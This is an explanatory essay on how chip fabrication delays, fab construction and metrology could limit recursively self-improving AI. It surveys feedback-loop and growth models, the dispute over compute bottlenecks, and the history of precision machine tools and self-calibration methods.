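# Physical fabrication and metrology as bottlenecks on recursively self-improving AI

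## How self-improving AI depends on chips, factories and measurement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more in making the next ones. They can contribute code, new training methods, chip layouts or, one day, the labour of robots in factories. This can speed up progress. But AI runs on chips, which take months to make in factories that take years to build. The machines in those factories must position and measure their work to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). How fast AI can improve itself therefore depends partly on how fast people and machines can do this physical work.

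In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) question whether this is certain. The explosion may fail to come if ideas get harder to find, or if some other input holds up the loop. Construction is an obvious candidate for that input. Good's argument goes from one design to the next, but a factory has to build each new computer before it can design a better one.

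Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon peter out. The broad sense is better for studying physical bottlenecks, because a chip takes the same number of weeks to manufacture whether a human or an AI designed it. It also covers what is already happening: by May 2026 Anthropic's models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026),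 the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

AI can contribute to its own improvement in three ways, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill from the Oxford research institute Forethought.

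In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods using existing chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though fine-tuning and other adjustments to a finished model are much faster.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). The same number of factories can then produce better chips, but it takes many months to fit the new technology into the production line and build up a stock of the new chips.

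In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips. Robots would mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the chip factories, known as fabs. The delay in this loop is the years it takes to build a fab.

These are round figures for loops that contain fast and slow parts. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but an improved ASML machine has to be built and installed first. Basic materials science can take far longer to reach a product. Ord calls this delay the "generation time". He says it ranges from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software scaffold around itself, to decades, for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the most advanced way of printing circuits with light.

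Forethought expects automation to reach the loops in order of delay, shortest first, with earlier loops still running as later ones start. Software comes first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies have data on how their own staff work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside a few firms, and the experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots. The paper gives rough probabilities and physical limits for each loop, and expects the delays to shrink as AI improves the technology behind them.

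A strong feedback loop can still grow slowly if it depends on a delayed step. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because 0.6% of them were released late, from the slow breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares this faster case to an AI that can reinvest its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first". The reactor doesn't prove anything about AI, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI whose growth depends on a slow step such as building factories.

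*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts it in a formula. When feedback amplifies small gains, their growth rate tends towards

ln *R* / *τ*

where *R* measures how strongly the loop amplifies a gain and *τ* is the feedback delay, the time between an improvement in AI and its return as greater ability to improve AI. Take *R* = 1.5. With a delay of three months, a gain doubles in about five months. With a delay of three years, the same loop needs about five years. So slow growth at the start is weak evidence that a loop is too feeble to sustain itself: it may only be long.

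### One chip, from design to data centre

The delays in the two chip loops come from how factories make chips. Engineers start with a description of what a circuit must do and use software to turn it into a map of billions of transistors (the microscopic switches that do the computing) and the wiring that connects them. The map has many layers. For each layer that the factory will print, a specialist workshop makes a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern.

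A supplier slices a cylinder of pure silicon into thin discs, called wafers, and polishes them extremely flat. The fab builds hundreds of copies of the same chip side by side on each wafer. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* names the main operations. Deposition lays a thin film of material on the wafer, which is then coated with photoresist, a material that reacts to light. Lithography then prints the pattern. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine projects light through the mask, and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. The wafer then moves slightly so that the machine can print the next copy. After chemicals develop the resist, etching removes the film wherever the resist has left it bare. Ionization bombards chosen regions with charged atoms to adjust how well they conduct electricity. The fab repeats the process many times,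 adding another film and pattern each time.

Every new layer has to line up with the one below. The error in that alignment is called overlay, and if it grows too large, wires miss the contacts they should touch, so the fab measures throughout production. Metrology is the measurement of what the machines have made, including line width, film thickness and the overlay between layers. Inspection is the search for defects such as stray particles. ASML sells metrology and inspection equipment for every step of chipmaking, from research to mass production.

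Each generation of chipmaking process is called a node and has a name such as "3 nm". The number once described a real dimension on the chip but is now mostly a label. A newer node still means smaller features and usually a longer, more intricate process, which increases the cycle time, or the time a wafer takes to pass through the fab. The cycle time can be up to three months, according to an interview on EUV published by WIoT Group. ECIA, an electronics trade association, says manufacturing as a whole takes from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the process, and that final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks.

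When the last layer is done, the fab tests the wafer electrically. According to STMicroelectronics' *The semiconductor*, the wafer then goes to an assembly plant, which cuts it into chips, called dies, and picks out the ones that work. The share that work is the yield. It is hard to keep high because losses multiply. If a process has a thousand steps and each one leaves 99.9% of the chips working, only about 37% still work at the end. In the packaging step that follows, according to Intel's *What are Semiconductors*, technicians mount each good die between a heat spreader and a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer. In an AI chip, the package usually also holds stacks of fast memory. After a final test, the chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a data centre, where it can train or run a model.

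### Quantity, delay and information

A step in this sequence can hold back self-improvement because there are too few units, the wait is too long, or each trial provides too little information. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the others.

EUV machines are an example of a quantity limit. ASML is the only company that makes them, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025), so the number it has delivered caps how many wafers the world's fabs can print with EUV each week. A better chip design gets more computing out of each wafer but doesn't increase the number of machines, whereas more money can, given time. Computing power can still grow quickly under a quantity limit. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling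 roughly every nine months.

Cycle time limits how soon a fab can produce the first wafer of a new design. Doubling the size of a fab can double its output, but if the process takes twelve weeks, the first wafer still takes twelve weeks. Extra machines reduce the time wafers spend queuing, but the layers must still be printed in order. Running more experiments in parallel does not shorten the wait when the choice of each experiment depends on the result of the last.

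Engineers can run into an information limit when they test a small process change. Suppose they adjust one etching step to try to raise the yield from 60% to 62%, then compare one wafer of 300 chips made the new way with one made the old way. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such wafers by about four percentage points, so the comparison cannot reveal a two-point gain. To detect it with reasonable confidence, they need about sixteen wafers of each kind, and more if defects cluster together, as they tend to. Even then, they cannot tell from the yield which step spoiled the failed chips. Measuring the etched lines directly might settle the matter with far fewer wafers, so metrology affects the speed of learning as well as the quality of the product.

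A more capable AI could choose more revealing experiments and learn more from the same readings. But Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge, and no reasoner can recover what the instruments failed to record. A single experiment can run into all of these limits. The sixteen trial wafers take up machines that could be filling customer orders, come back after months, and may still leave the cause of a failure unclear.

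### Why the software loop needs chips too

The software loop leaves the chips as they are and is certainly the quickest of the loops, but its experiments and training runs still need computing power. They also take time, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people now find an overnight explosion plausible for that reason.

Researchers seldom know in advance which change to an algorithm will improve a large model, so they test changes on smaller models and scale up the ones that seem to work. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of the models it released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were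 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. The margins of error are wide. Experiments also tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

Digital researchers also need chips. Ord writes their total labour as *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to them and *A* is the efficiency of the software. Better software therefore yields more labour from the same hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. However, these AI researchers would have to share the hardware with their own experiments. Anthropic expects that if AI came to build its successors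 without human help, the pace of development would depend on the supply of computing power, or on how fast the systems found ways to use it more efficiently.

It is unclear how much a fixed stock of chips would limit the software loop. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may have to grow this way because a test on a small model may reveal little about what works in a huge one. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones, and further research might improve the method. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, because few outsiders have seen these figures.

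## What growth models say about slow physical steps

Suppose a team of engineers works in ten-week rounds. They spend two weeks studying results and deciding what to try, and eight weeks waiting for a factory to make the wafers. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, each round would take eight weeks and the team would complete 1.25 times as many rounds a year, which is the most that faster thinking alone could achieve.

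In general, if thinking takes up a share *s* of the time, making it instant multiplies the speed by

1 / (1 − *s*)

If thinking were instant, the speed-up would be 1.25 with *s* = 0.2, as here, and 5 with *s* = 0.8. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split work among many processors. If thinking becomes *k* times faster instead of instant, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Tenfold faster thinking gives a speed-up of 3.6 when *s* = 0.8 and 1.22 when *s* = 0.2. The second figure is close to its limit of 1.25, so when most of the time is spent waiting, a modest AI is enough to get most of the possible speed-up.

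The formula measures progress in rounds completed, but a good researcher also needs fewer rounds. If the AI chooses experiments well enough to halve the number the team needs, progress is 2.5 times as fast, even with *s* = 0.2. The formula also treats the eight weeks as fixed, but an AI might find ways to shorten them.

### When improvement feeds itself

A speed-up of this kind happens once, whereas recursive self-improvement requires gains that build on each other. Cunningham and colleagues work out when gains do this. They start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which researchers improve a technology and each advance changes how hard the next one is. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls.

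Whether growth speeds up by itself depends on how much faster improvements arrive when *A* is 1% higher, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. Economists call this ratio of percentages an elasticity. If improvements arrive exactly 1% faster, *A* keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If they arrive less than 1% faster, growth fades unless someone keeps adding researchers or chips. If they arrive more than 1% faster, growth speeds up by itself, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

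Today's efficiency affects tomorrow's improvements through two paths. In the direct path, researchers build on what they have, but the easy ideas have already been found. The elasticity of this path is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors. The other path runs through AI, as better algorithms make more capable models, which help find better algorithms. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total effect is the sum of the two strengths.

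Suppose the direct path has a strength of 0.5. On the AI path, 1% more efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The strength of the AI path is the product of these two effects, 0.4, so weakness in either one weakens the whole path. The total is then 0.9, and growth fades. If models become useful enough that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.7%, the total rises to 1.06 and growth accelerates.

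The parameters of these models are hard to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so efficiency has risen in proportion to effort. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. They have almost no evidence on how much each extra point helps research, so they calculate how much it would have to help for self-improvement to sustain itself. Each point would have to make research about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

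For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet shown that AI clearly sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold boost, which is about 9% per point, compounded, and too little for self-sustaining acceleration.

Both percentages are rough, and the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to show whether the threshold has been met. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold boost is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only the human part of research, which also needs computing power. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest points may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about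 7%, and 9% would then be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

A loop can also pass the test today and fail it later. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Overall efficiency is then given by

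1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If AI improves *A*₂ without limit, *A* rises to *A*₁ and stops there. The same arithmetic applied to the ten-week rounds, where the waiting time set the limit. Cunningham and colleagues call the rise in *A* a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also starts to improve *A*₁.

The analysis so far has held the stock of chips fixed. If capable AI earns money that pays for more chips, a loop that fails the test on software alone may pass it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with feedback between research sectors and from output back to research. Fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. This result held despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advanced fast enough, but slow physical work puts that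 condition in doubt.

### What a long delay does to growth

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the strength of the feedback and doesn't include delays. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, does include delays. In its formula ln *R* / *τ*, *R* is a reproduction number that compares the extra research productivity a small gain in capability eventually returns with the extra difficulty it adds to the next step. Only gains that survive the whole development process count toward *R*, so a better transistor designed by AI adds nothing if no factory can make it.

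Call the yearly growth rate of such a gain *g* and the feedback delay *τ*. Let *m* be the rate at which the gain would fade if nothing came back. The faster research moves, the higher *m* is, so it can stand for research throughput. Then

*g* + *m* = *m* × *R* × exp(−*gτ*)

The last factor appears because the help arriving now comes from the gain a time *τ* ago, when it was smaller. After dividing both sides by *m*, the term *g*/*m* vanishes as throughput rises without limit. This leaves *R* × exp(−*gτ*) = 1, so *g* can never exceed ln *R* / *τ*.

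With *R* = 2, a gain can double at most once per delay. Growing sixteenfold therefore takes at least one year if the delay is three months, and at least twelve years if the delay is three years.

Adding researchers, human or artificial, does little to overcome a long delay. With *R* = 2, a delay of three years and *m* = 1 per year, the equation gives a doubling time of 3.9 years. Increasing throughput tenfold shortens this to 3.1 years. Cutting the delay to three months, with the original throughput, shortens it to about one year.

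This limit applies to small gains beyond the course AI was already on. Total capability can rise faster for other reasons, such as heavy spending. *R* also changes over time. In Burtsev's simplest version, research gets harder as a given approach nears its ceiling, and *R* halves whenever the remaining room for improvement does, unless AI becomes more helpful to research in the meantime. A new approach can create more room for improvement. Feedback can speed progress even if *R* never reaches one. In one such scenario, invented for the paper, it shortens the time to superintelligent AI from 96 years to 74.

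AI development has short and long loops, and the equation can cover both. For example, if a software path has a delay of three months and an *R* of 0.9, and a chip path has a delay of three years and an *R* of 0.3, the total *R* is 1.2, so gains grow. But even with unlimited throughput, they double only every three years, because the software path cannot sustain itself without the chip path. If the software path alone had an *R* of 1.2, gains would double about every eleven months. The same total *R* can therefore produce very different growth rates, as with the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor.

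The chip production loop is the slowest, with a delay of years, but it may also be the most dependable. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research might not do so by itself, because ideas tend to get harder to find, whereas a second factory can copy the first. The chip production loop is closer to automated production, and the software loop is closer to automated research.

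Burtsev treats a hardware shortage as a separate limit that does not change *R* but caps what people can run. However fast software improves, a system can be deployed only if the available chips, power and buildings can supply the computing power it needs. In the paper's example, a superintelligent AI needs 100 times the computing power of one that is competent at a broad range of tasks, and physical capacity grows by about 28% a year. Software alone would take about 12 years to get from the competent AI to the superintelligent one.

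The outcome depends on how much capacity is available at the start. If capacity starts at eight times what the first system needs, it reaches 100 times that requirement in about 10 years, before the software is ready. If it starts at twice the requirement, reaching that level takes nearly 16 years, and the software is finished before there are enough chips. If it starts at three quarters of the requirement, even the first system is delayed by a little over a year. These inputs are invented, and the growth rate looks low because sales of AI computing power have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

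### Can thought replace experiments?

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. If better thinking can make up for that, the software loop may go far without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well it does. They combine computing power for experiments, *K*, with cognitive labour, *L*, into research effort, *F*:

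*F* = (*γKᵖ* + (1 − *γ*)*Lᵖ*)¹ᐟᵖ, where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight on computing power, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input replaces the other. At *σ* = 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so more of one alone is useless. Between 0 and 1, more thinking always helps, but effort approaches a ceiling that depends on the computing power. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. With *σ* = 0.5, the formula becomes the speed-up formula for the ten-week rounds, and *γ* is the share of time spent waiting.

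Research effort then improves the algorithms:

yearly improvement in *A* = *θ* × *Aᵘ* × *Fᵛ*

The constant *θ* sets the scale, *u* describes how past progress affects new progress, and *v*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms mean more AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows along with *A*. Whether *A* then grows explosively depends on *σ*:

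| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *u* + *v* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *u* + (1 − *γ*)*v* > 1 |
| Below 1 | *u* > 1 |

If *σ* is below one, the shortage of computing power eventually makes extra AI researchers useless. Explosive growth then requires each percentage gain in *A* to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible, because under it a fixed team of humans would have set off an explosion without any AI. The software loop's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether *σ* is above or below one.

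They estimated *σ* from how companies' purchases changed with prices, using 27 yearly observations of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Each 1% fall in its relative price went with about 2.58% more research computing per employee. This gives a *σ* of about 2.58, which means that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

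But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the leading models, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments of that size a laboratory can run. This version gave an estimate for *σ* of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

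The two versions lead to different interpretations of the same history, in which laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. One version uses the price of a calculation, which was falling, so the growing share means that laboratories bought vastly more calculations and used them in place of people. The other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which was rising faster than wages. Since laboratories spent a growing share on these experiments even as they became more expensive, they probably couldn't replace them with more work by people.

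The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year suggests the opposite, with final training runs taking less than a tenth of the spending. The assumption is a bigger problem in the version with large experiments, because it fixes the number of such experiments in advance and puts training computing on both sides of the fitted equation. The close fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation, is therefore partly automatic.

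The higher estimate, 2.58, is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, below the critical threshold of one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is about one standard error below one, so the true value could be on either side of that threshold. Using only the years from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

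### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Without good data from AI research, sceptics of a software explosion have borrowed elasticities from other fields. An essay from Epoch AI cites an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates what such values would imply for the pace of software progress. The middle column below gives the maximum pace with unlimited thinking and fixed computing power, when the two inputs have equal weight. The last column applies the same formula to a thousandfold increase in thinking.

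| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on speed-up | Speed-up from 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.71 | about 6 | 4.9 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 1 | none | 32 |

If AI research resembled manufacturing, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds this hard to believe, because abundant researchers could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and optimise all the software a laboratory uses. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts any below 30, which puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This is informed judgement, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept the low ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the kind of work. Engineers who spend eight weeks of every ten waiting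 could complete at most 1.25 times as many rounds, even if the rest of their work took no time.

Davidson also thinks that computing power is the wrong thing to count, because what researchers need is experiments, and an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training lets the same chips run twice as many. This is right for small experiments. But Whitfill and Wu note that a laboratory's biggest training runs benefit equally from the better algorithm, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

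That is good evidence against a strict need for large experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the stock grew enormously over the same ten years. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. Some good ideas may be of little use until there is enough computing power to apply them. Or researchers may have found ideas that help large runs because they were scaling up and looking for them. The reply is much weaker for a chip factory, since a better training algorithm does not reduce the number of wafers that a test needs.

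Another reply is that economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, close to one, perhaps because firms invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That is conceivable for software, but reorganising a factory requires ordering, installing and adjusting machines. Davidson also imagines AIs replacing computing altogether by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, but grants that nobody could do this in practice. The AIs would themselves run on chips, and would use far more computing power on the arithmetic than running the network directly would.

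The borrowed estimates are also based on the number of workers, while AIs become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of an average one, and their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the effect is probably real. Greater talent raises the ceiling set by the bottleneck only if brilliant researchers get more out of each experiment, not if each one merely does the work of many ordinary researchers.

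Davidson's remaining points are mostly reasons for doubt. Elasticities are hard to measure, and the usual studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. This makes the sceptics' estimates less reliable, but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. At such extremes, computing power could limit progress more than the formula predicts. There may also be ways to improve AI without experiments that need a lot of computing power, such as building better software around a finished model. One such method would be enough for an intelligence explosion if it could improve AI far enough.

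Davidson concludes that computing power probably would not hold back the early stages of a software explosion, and that an elasticity of 0.83 instead of 1 makes little difference until thinking has increased about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the difference matters sooner, since a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up progress 10 times with an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times with an elasticity of 1. Davidson very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that better software alone will have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

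### Bottlenecks that automation removes

A bottleneck matters less if AI keeps taking over the tasks that cause it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can. Capability is the share that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If capability improves too slowly, the human tasks limit overall progress, and if efficiency does, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed one.

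The capability estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on tests by the evaluation group METR, in which the length of task that leading models complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The efficiency estimate is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges spanning the published evidence, both requirements held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

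Small changes in this ratio matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues use earlier estimates of a similar quantity, between 1.2 and 1.9, to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. An estimate from computer chess is 0.83, and at that value progress would slow down.

Tadepalli's central case assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, low enough to create a bottleneck. An explosion remains possible because the share of tasks that need humans keeps shrinking. If a fifth of the tasks stayed human forever, research effort under the formula could never exceed about 62 times what humans could achieve alone. The cap is this high partly because researchers freed from the other tasks can all move to the remaining fifth. Waiting time cannot be reduced this way, because extra engineers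 do not make a wafer finish sooner.

The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training. It tests whether AI thinking can replace human thinking, so a software explosion could meet both of the model's requirements and still run short of experiments.

### What the models leave open

None of these elasticity estimates comes from a chip factory; they describe AI laboratories, manufacturing or whole economies. We cannot infer from OpenAI's budget how many trial wafers a highly skilled process engineer could do without. Even for software, Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much time-consuming steps, such as long training runs, hold back progress.

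Modelers also have to decide what counts as one loop. The chip technology loop has both fast and slow steps, and an average delay doesn't accurately describe any of them. Engineers would use the fast steps more as the slow ones increasingly held up their work, and AI might shorten some delays but not others. Modelers can use the equations to calculate the effects of such changes, but they have to get the delays themselves from factory records.

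Most of these models assume that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much weight this assumption deserves. Economists have found that improving a given product takes more and more research. But when a product becomes too hard to improve, firms may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement, so progress across the economy need not slow down. Which account fits chipmaking depends partly on whether engineers in the past exhausted each technique before finding another.

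## How machine tools became more precise than the tools that made them

Machine tools are powered machines that cut and grind metal, such as lathes and milling machines. They have become more precise over time, even though other machine tools make many of their parts. If a machine could never make anything more accurate than itself, errors would have accumulated and made each generation slightly worse than the last. Around 1800 the best workshops measured in micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). Today each mirror in the most advanced lithography machines must be accurate to about a tenth of a nanometre, according to *Manufacturing technologies toward extreme precision* (Zhang, Yan and Kuriyagawa, 2019).

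Machine tools are an earlier example of a technology that helps improve itself. Each improvement had to be made in metal, so their history gives some idea of how fast a physical loop of self-improvement can run and what slows it down.

### Flat surfaces from three rough plates

A machine part slides in a straight line only if the surface under it is flat, so building a precise machine starts with making a flat surface. According to *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 paper, the only way to make a flat surface without copying an existing one is to make three at once. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth made this method famous in the 1830s, and the Grace's Guide page *Joseph Whitworth* reprints his account.

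Whitworth coated one metal plate with a thin layer of colouring and rubbed a second plate over it. The colour marked the high spots, which he shaved down with a hand scraper. After enough rounds the two plates touched all over. But they could still be curved, with one bulging where the other was hollow, so he took a third plate and fitted all three to one another.

Suppose plate A bulges by 10 µm in the middle. A worker scrapes plates B and C to fit A, which leaves each of them hollow by 10 µm. When the worker puts B against C, they touch at the edges and leave a 20 µm gap in the middle, twice the error in A. The worker scrapes down the edges of B and C, uses them to correct A, and repeats the process.

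In general, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three surfaces above a perfect plane. Two plates fit when every high spot on one meets an equally deep hollow on the other, so their heights add up to zero. If every pair fits, then

*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0, *c* + *a* = 0

The first two equations make *a* equal to *c*. The third then makes both of them zero, and *b* as well.

There is a complication. To put two plates face to face, the worker has to turn one over, which swaps its left and right. If *x* and *y* are distances from the centre, the point (*x*, *y*) on plate A touches the point (−*x*, *y*) on plate B. Following the fit around all three plates now gives

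*a*(*x*, *y*) = −*a*(−*x*, *y*)

A bulge in the middle cannot satisfy this, because it is as high on the left as on the right. A twist can. If *a* = *kxy*, two opposite corners are high and the other two are low, and three plates with this same twist fit each other perfectly in every pairing. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a guide for machine builders, demonstrates the problem with marks on three square sheets of paper. The cure is to give one plate a quarter turn before comparing it, so that high corners meet high corners and the colour shows the mismatch. (A pattern of four high and four low sectors survives quarter turns too, but an eighth of a turn exposes it.)

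The method does not depend on the scraper being accurate. It needs only a comparison that shows errors smaller than the present ones, and a way to remove even smaller amounts of metal. Goodeve and Shelley, in an 1877 book that the Royal Society excerpts, describe a worker taking off metal as minute shavings or fine powder. Progress stops when the remaining errors are too small for the colour to reveal.

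### Separating two errors with two readings

Measuring instruments pose a similar problem, because an inspector who finds an error has to work out whether it lies in the part or in the instrument. Suppose the inspector runs a gauge up the edge of a metal square to check that it is upright, and the edge appears to lean outwards by 7 µm. The error could come from the square or from the slide that carries the gauge. The inspector turns the square around, so that the same edge faces the other way, and measures again. The edge now appears to lean inwards by 3 µm.

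Turning the square reversed the effect of the slide's error but not the square's own error. If *P* is the error of the part and *I* is the error of the instrument, then

*P* + *I* = 7 and *P* − *I* = −3

Adding the equations gives *P* = 2, and subtracting them gives *I* = 5. The inspector has measured the square with a less accurate slide, and now knows how to correct the slide too.

This is the reversal method, which the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering explains with a similar example. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys techniques for measuring parts accurately without an externally calibrated reference. Engineers have reversals for straightness, flatness, levels and scales. Most require only simple algebra and trigonometry, according to a course description from the precision engineering society ASPE.

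But the algebra assumes the errors stay the same between readings. If the slide warms up and shifts by 1 µm in the meantime, both answers are wrong by half a micrometre. Averaging repeated readings reduces random scatter, but not steady drift. So a machine has to be repeatable before anyone can make it accurate, and repeatability comes from stiff frames, good bearings and a constant temperature.

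### From Maudslay's screws to computer correction

Whitworth learned his trade partly in Henry Maudslay's London workshop, which he joined in 1825. According to Weinhoffer (2017), in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method*, Maudslay's lathe from around 1800 was the first machine that could cut standard screw threads. A screw turns rotation into small, countable distances. Maudslay's bench micrometer of about 1805 had a screw with 100 threads to the inch and a dial with 100 divisions, so each division represented a ten-thousandth of an inch, or 2.5 µm.

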